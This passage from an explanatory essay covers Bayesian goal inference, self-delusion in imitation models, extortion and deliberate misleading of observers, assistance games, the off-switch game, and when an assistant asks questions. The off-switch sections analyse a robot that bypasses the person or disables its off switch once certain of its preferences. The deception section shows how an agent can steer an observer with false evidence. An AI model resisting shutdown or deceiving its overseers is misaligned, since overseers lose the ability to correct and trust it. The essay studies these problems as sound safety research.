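| Two steps towards the library | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| The visitor objects | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The deluded model hears the objection and keeps walking to the library.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot machines. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. Each time an imitator that treats its own choices as evidence plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine, rather than any given rival, is the best by six. A loss should divide those odds by three, so playing the machine and losing still doubles them. In two of three simulated runs, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions was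 mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, because its own words are actions and the user's words are observations. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text usually had a reason for naming an author, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and defends it in the sentences that follow. As Ortega and colleagues point out, this mistake does little harm when the user's words already make the hidden facts clear. It does the most harm when the user has said little, which is also when an assistant most needs to infer what they want.

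More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because in that data actions are evidence about the goal. Ortega and colleagues instead have the model take its own steps during training, while an expert who knows the goal indicates at each point what they would have done. The loss penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. Since the model's own steps no longer depend on the goal, the network learns not to treat them as evidence about it. The expert must be available during training, because once the model departs from a recorded path, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done next. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), later work has developed methods for learning such a policy when the expert can see the hidden context and the imitator can't.

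Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes the delusion. They identify a related error, in which a model misjudges its own future moves. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first move wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, a quarter start with a heart and win, and an eighth play three diamonds. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three, although it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then play two more. Retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of games it starts with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Developers train chatbots on their own outputs through reinforcement learning, so current models should be less prone to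 both errors than a pure predictor would be.

### What language models do with their own words

Language models treat their own output differently from other text. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to produce long lists of random adult heights. They tried to predict each number from the model's activations eight tokens earlier. The predictions improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's plan becomes firmer as its own text accumulates. But the models always produced their most likely continuation, and lists generated this way can become repetitive, which would also make later numbers easier to predict.

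In a second experiment, the experimenters gave the models 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had them continue the list. They then gave each model only its own 64 numbers and asked for more. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own. Its own numbers could not have contained more information about the distribution than the real ones, so the improvement must come from how the model processes familiar text. But with a true mean of 30, Llama started further from the mean after its own numbers, and for Qwen none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

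A model's own earlier text does more harm when it is wrong. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37 per cent. When the wrong answers came as suggestions from the user, it fell by 39 per cent. On controversial questions, the models abandoned their usual position in 28 per cent of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18 per cent when it came from the user.

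Repetition made this worse. Gemma 2 9B's answers to hard science questions had an average entropy of 0.86 bits with no earlier answer in its context, 0.20 bits after five copies of the same earlier answer, and zero after ten. The copies were not independent evidence, and in the tests with wrong answers, the experimenters chose those answers at random. A model that has wrongly guessed what a user wants could become more certain of its guess just by repeating it.

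*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that added one sentence to a model's reasoning, claiming that its second-choice move was the correct one. The model always switched to that move when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and it still switched 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form had much less effect.

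Models can often detect these errors in text that appears to come from another source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models correct mistakes in outside text far more often than the same mistakes in their own output. This is almost the reverse of what Ortega and colleagues recommend, since the models seem to distinguish their own text from outside text and treat their own as more reliable.

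Reasoning before answering helps in some cases. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns. Earlier errors made new ones more likely, and larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned at length were unaffected. However, keeping a total is a simple task, and Nam and colleagues misled Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it was reasoning, within a limit.

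Results on training are mixed too. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that training models on artificial errors and their corrections barely helped, partly because those errors differed from the models' own. Nam and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 62 per cent on questions about characters' motives after three planted wrong answers, while one given ordinary reinforcement learning scored 42 per cent. Training on planted mistakes did not reliably help the model correct its own mistakes in a live conversation.

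### Opponents who respond

Unlike a walker watched from a distance, an opponent in a game has a stake in what the observer concludes, because those conclusions determine the observer's next move. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting is always better in a single round, but each game lasted 100 rounds, so players could reward and punish each other.

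The learning agents were small networks that took in the whole history of the current game. They played half their games against one another and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the opponent's moves.

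Agents trained in this way ended up cooperating with one another. Weis and colleagues took the process apart to find out why:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. Within a single game, with its weights fixed, it worked out how its opponent played and moved to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just often enough to make the other player cooperate while keeping the larger share of the points.
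3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each made cooperation pay for the other, so both cooperated more within each game, and training then reinforced this.

Both halves of the training mix were necessary. Agents that never met the fixed strategies ended up defecting against one another because they had no reason to learn to adapt. Agents that received their opponent's identity at the start also ended up defecting. An agent that knows it faces another learner can defect from the first round, and an opponent has nothing to gain by trying to influence it.

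Weis and colleagues studied small networks playing one game, and measured the agents' moves rather than their beliefs. The last step was also fragile, since with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm some pairs of extorting agents began to cooperate and later went back to defecting. Whether language models trained against varied opponents would develop in the same way is an open question.

Training with more varied partners doesn't always produce an agent that adapts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with one of four letters. Different Alices use different codes, and Bob learns the true number after each round. If a code gives each number its own letter, there are 24 possible codes. Seeing the letter for one number leaves six of them,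 a second number leaves two, and a third identifies the code. A single network trained as Bob did well with a small pool of Alices, but as the pool grew, it learned one compromise strategy and used it with all of them. An agent that inferred its partner's intentions and then picked from a set of specialised strategies did better. Diverse training partners make it useful for a network to infer who it is playing with, but the network may still learn an easier strategy instead.

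### How a predictable observer can be steered

Extortion works even on an observer whose inferences are correct. Suppose a player in the same prisoner's dilemma cooperates 80 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates, and never after its opponent defects. The opponent soon works this out. Each time it cooperates, it gives up 1 point now and gains an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points in the next round, so it does best by always cooperating. It then averages 0.6 points a round, while the extorting player averages 1.2. The extorting player relies on the opponent to infer its strategy correctly and choose the best response. If the opponent always defected, whatever it saw, both would end up with nothing and the extorting player would have to try another strategy.

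An agent can also mislead an observer by giving it false evidence. Suppose a walker wants to reach the library without meeting the observer, who will wait at the library or the café, whichever seems the more likely destination. The observer initially gives each a probability of 0.5 and assumes that walkers step towards their goal with probability 0.88. The walker takes one step towards the café, the observer raises the café's probability to 0.88 and goes there, and the walker turns round and heads for the library. An agent that knows an observer's prior and likelihood can calculate what the observer will conclude from each action, and choose the action that leads to the conclusion that suits it best.

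The observer is wrong because its likelihood describes walkers who don't know they are being watched. If it thought that half of all walkers were trying to mislead it in this way, the probability of a first step towards the café would be 0.5 for both destinations, and it would learn nothing from that step. It would no longer be fooled, but it would also learn less from the honest walkers.

### Assistance as a game

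People can steer an observer for good reasons too, such as showing an assistant what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot doesn't adopt these preferences as its own, so if it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should aim to get coffee for them rather than for itself.

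Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play this game perfectly by tracking only the current situation and its posterior over the person's preferences. They also show that the person should not always behave as they would alone. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49.

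Working alone, she would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is working alone concludes that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1 to her, or 0.75 on average if all values were equally likely at first. It therefore makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

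Her choice is informative because she made it to teach the robot what she values. A robot that assumes she is only acting on her preferences will believe that she values the two exactly equally, while one that knows she is teaching will conclude only that the values are close. Both robots make the right thing here. In general, though, an assistant needs a likelihood that covers people who know they are being observed, as did the players who described flights to an assistant in Lin and colleagues' study.

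### The off-switch argument

The same uncertainty about preferences can give a robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with three options. It can carry out a plan at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. If U is the plan's value to the person, and the person allows the plan with probability π(U), the advantage of waiting is

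Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs about U. Suppose the robot thinks that the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A well-informed person would allow the plan only if it were good, so waiting is worth 0.6, and its advantage is 0.4. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99, an advantage of only 0.01.

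Even this small advantage can disappear if the person sometimes judges wrongly. If the robot thinks the plan is good with probability p, and the person judges it correctly with probability q, waiting is worth p + q − 1 and acting is worth 2p − 1. So if the robot thinks the plan is more likely good than bad, waiting is better only when q is greater than p.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person is always right | Wait, if the person is right 90% of the time |
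|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

The calculation uses the robot's own beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) defines the robot's uncertainty as a subjective belief about the plan's value. Suppose waiting takes up 0.05 worth of the person's time and attention. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the plan is good will act at once, since waiting would gain it only 0.01. If the correct probability is 0.6, acting yields 0.2 on average, while waiting would yield 0.55. An observer who overestimates how reliably people pursue their goals can easily become this overconfident.

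### The fully updated robot

The main objection to the argument is that the robot's incentive to accept correction can fail when correction matters most. As a robot keeps observing a person, it becomes more certain of what they want. Once it has learned everything it can from their behaviour, it gains nothing by waiting and will carry out its plans whether or not the person agrees. That does no harm if its conclusions are right. But if its model of behaviour is wrong, it will be certain of the wrong preferences and will interpret an attempt to switch it off as the person's mistake.

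Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own results support the premise. They show that the advantage of waiting falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does, and that a robot with no uncertainty will wait only for a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person communicates preferences imperfectly.

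One reply is that the person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences could still choose a plan that the person knows would be disastrous. The robot would have a reason to wait only if it recognised that it might be missing something.

Another reply is that a well-designed robot need never become certain. People's tastes change, so old evidence should gradually lose weight, and past behaviour doesn't always show what people want in new situations. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty, and asks whether they could design priors that favour deferring to people. However, some kinds of doubt don't help. Behaviour can never rule out that a person always works against their own goals,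 but this doubt makes the person's decision about the off switch less trustworthy, which lowers q and therefore the value of waiting.

These replies make deference more likely but don't guarantee it. A robot that waits only because it expects to learn something will stop waiting when it no longer expects to learn. The argument therefore depends on the robot having a good model of people and an accurate sense of how wrong that model could be. If a developer wants the robot to accept being switched off even when it is confidently mistaken, the robot needs another reason to defer.

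### When an assistant should ask

Letting a person veto a plan is like asking them a yes-or-no question. An assistant can use the same calculation to decide whether any question is worth the trouble. *Value of Information* defines the value of a question as the expected improvement in the assistant's decision:

VoI(question) = Σ P(answer) × V(beliefs after the answer) − V(current beliefs)

V is the expected value of the best available action under the given beliefs. The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden on the user of answering it. Otherwise, the assistant acts.

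In the example where the traveller is equally likely to care mostly about price or mostly about duration, the best second-round recommendation without asking had an expected value of −0.60. If the assistant asks which matters more, it can recommend the right flight either way. Each flight is worth −0.55 to the traveller who prefers it, so asking raises the expected value by 0.05. The assistant would be certain to recommend the traveller's favourite flight, instead of having a one-half chance, but the two flights are so close in value that a busy traveller might prefer not to be asked. An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure would ask here without considering how little the answer improves the recommendation.

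The method uses a language model to estimate the user's likely preferences, predict the answers to each candidate question, and revise the estimates after each imagined answer. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing one of 100 animals, worth 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, worth 10 points
- recommending a flight after seeing five of the user's earlier choices
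- shopping online from a request with details missing, such as "buy a t-shirt"

The experimenters compared the value-of-information method with four alternatives: never asking questions, asking a fixed number, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the fixed number and the threshold separately for each setting. The value-of-information method was not tuned, yet it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings. The table shows Gemini's average score on animals and diseases combined, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

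| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the best alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 | Never ask |

The best alternative changed with the cost of asking a question, so a developer who chose one in advance would often have chosen badly. But the method did worse than the best alternative when that cost was high, and at the highest cost it would have done better to ask nothing. It must have overestimated the value of some answers.

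Inconsistent updating could cause this. The method takes revised beliefs directly from the language model instead of computing them with Bayes' rule, and many models' beliefs drift in ways that a Bayesian observer's would not. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure that a plan is good, and would be 80 per cent sure after either answer to an irrelevant question. With the payoffs from the off-switch example, acting would appear to be worth 0.2 before the question and 0.6 after it, so the question would seem to be worth 0.4 when it is worth nothing. The martingale property rules out this mistake for a Bayesian observer.

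The models' confidence was also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was ten times the penalty for a wrong animal. The experimenters supplied the candidate questions and penalized each one equally. A real assistant would have to generate the questions itself, and a user's tenth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first.
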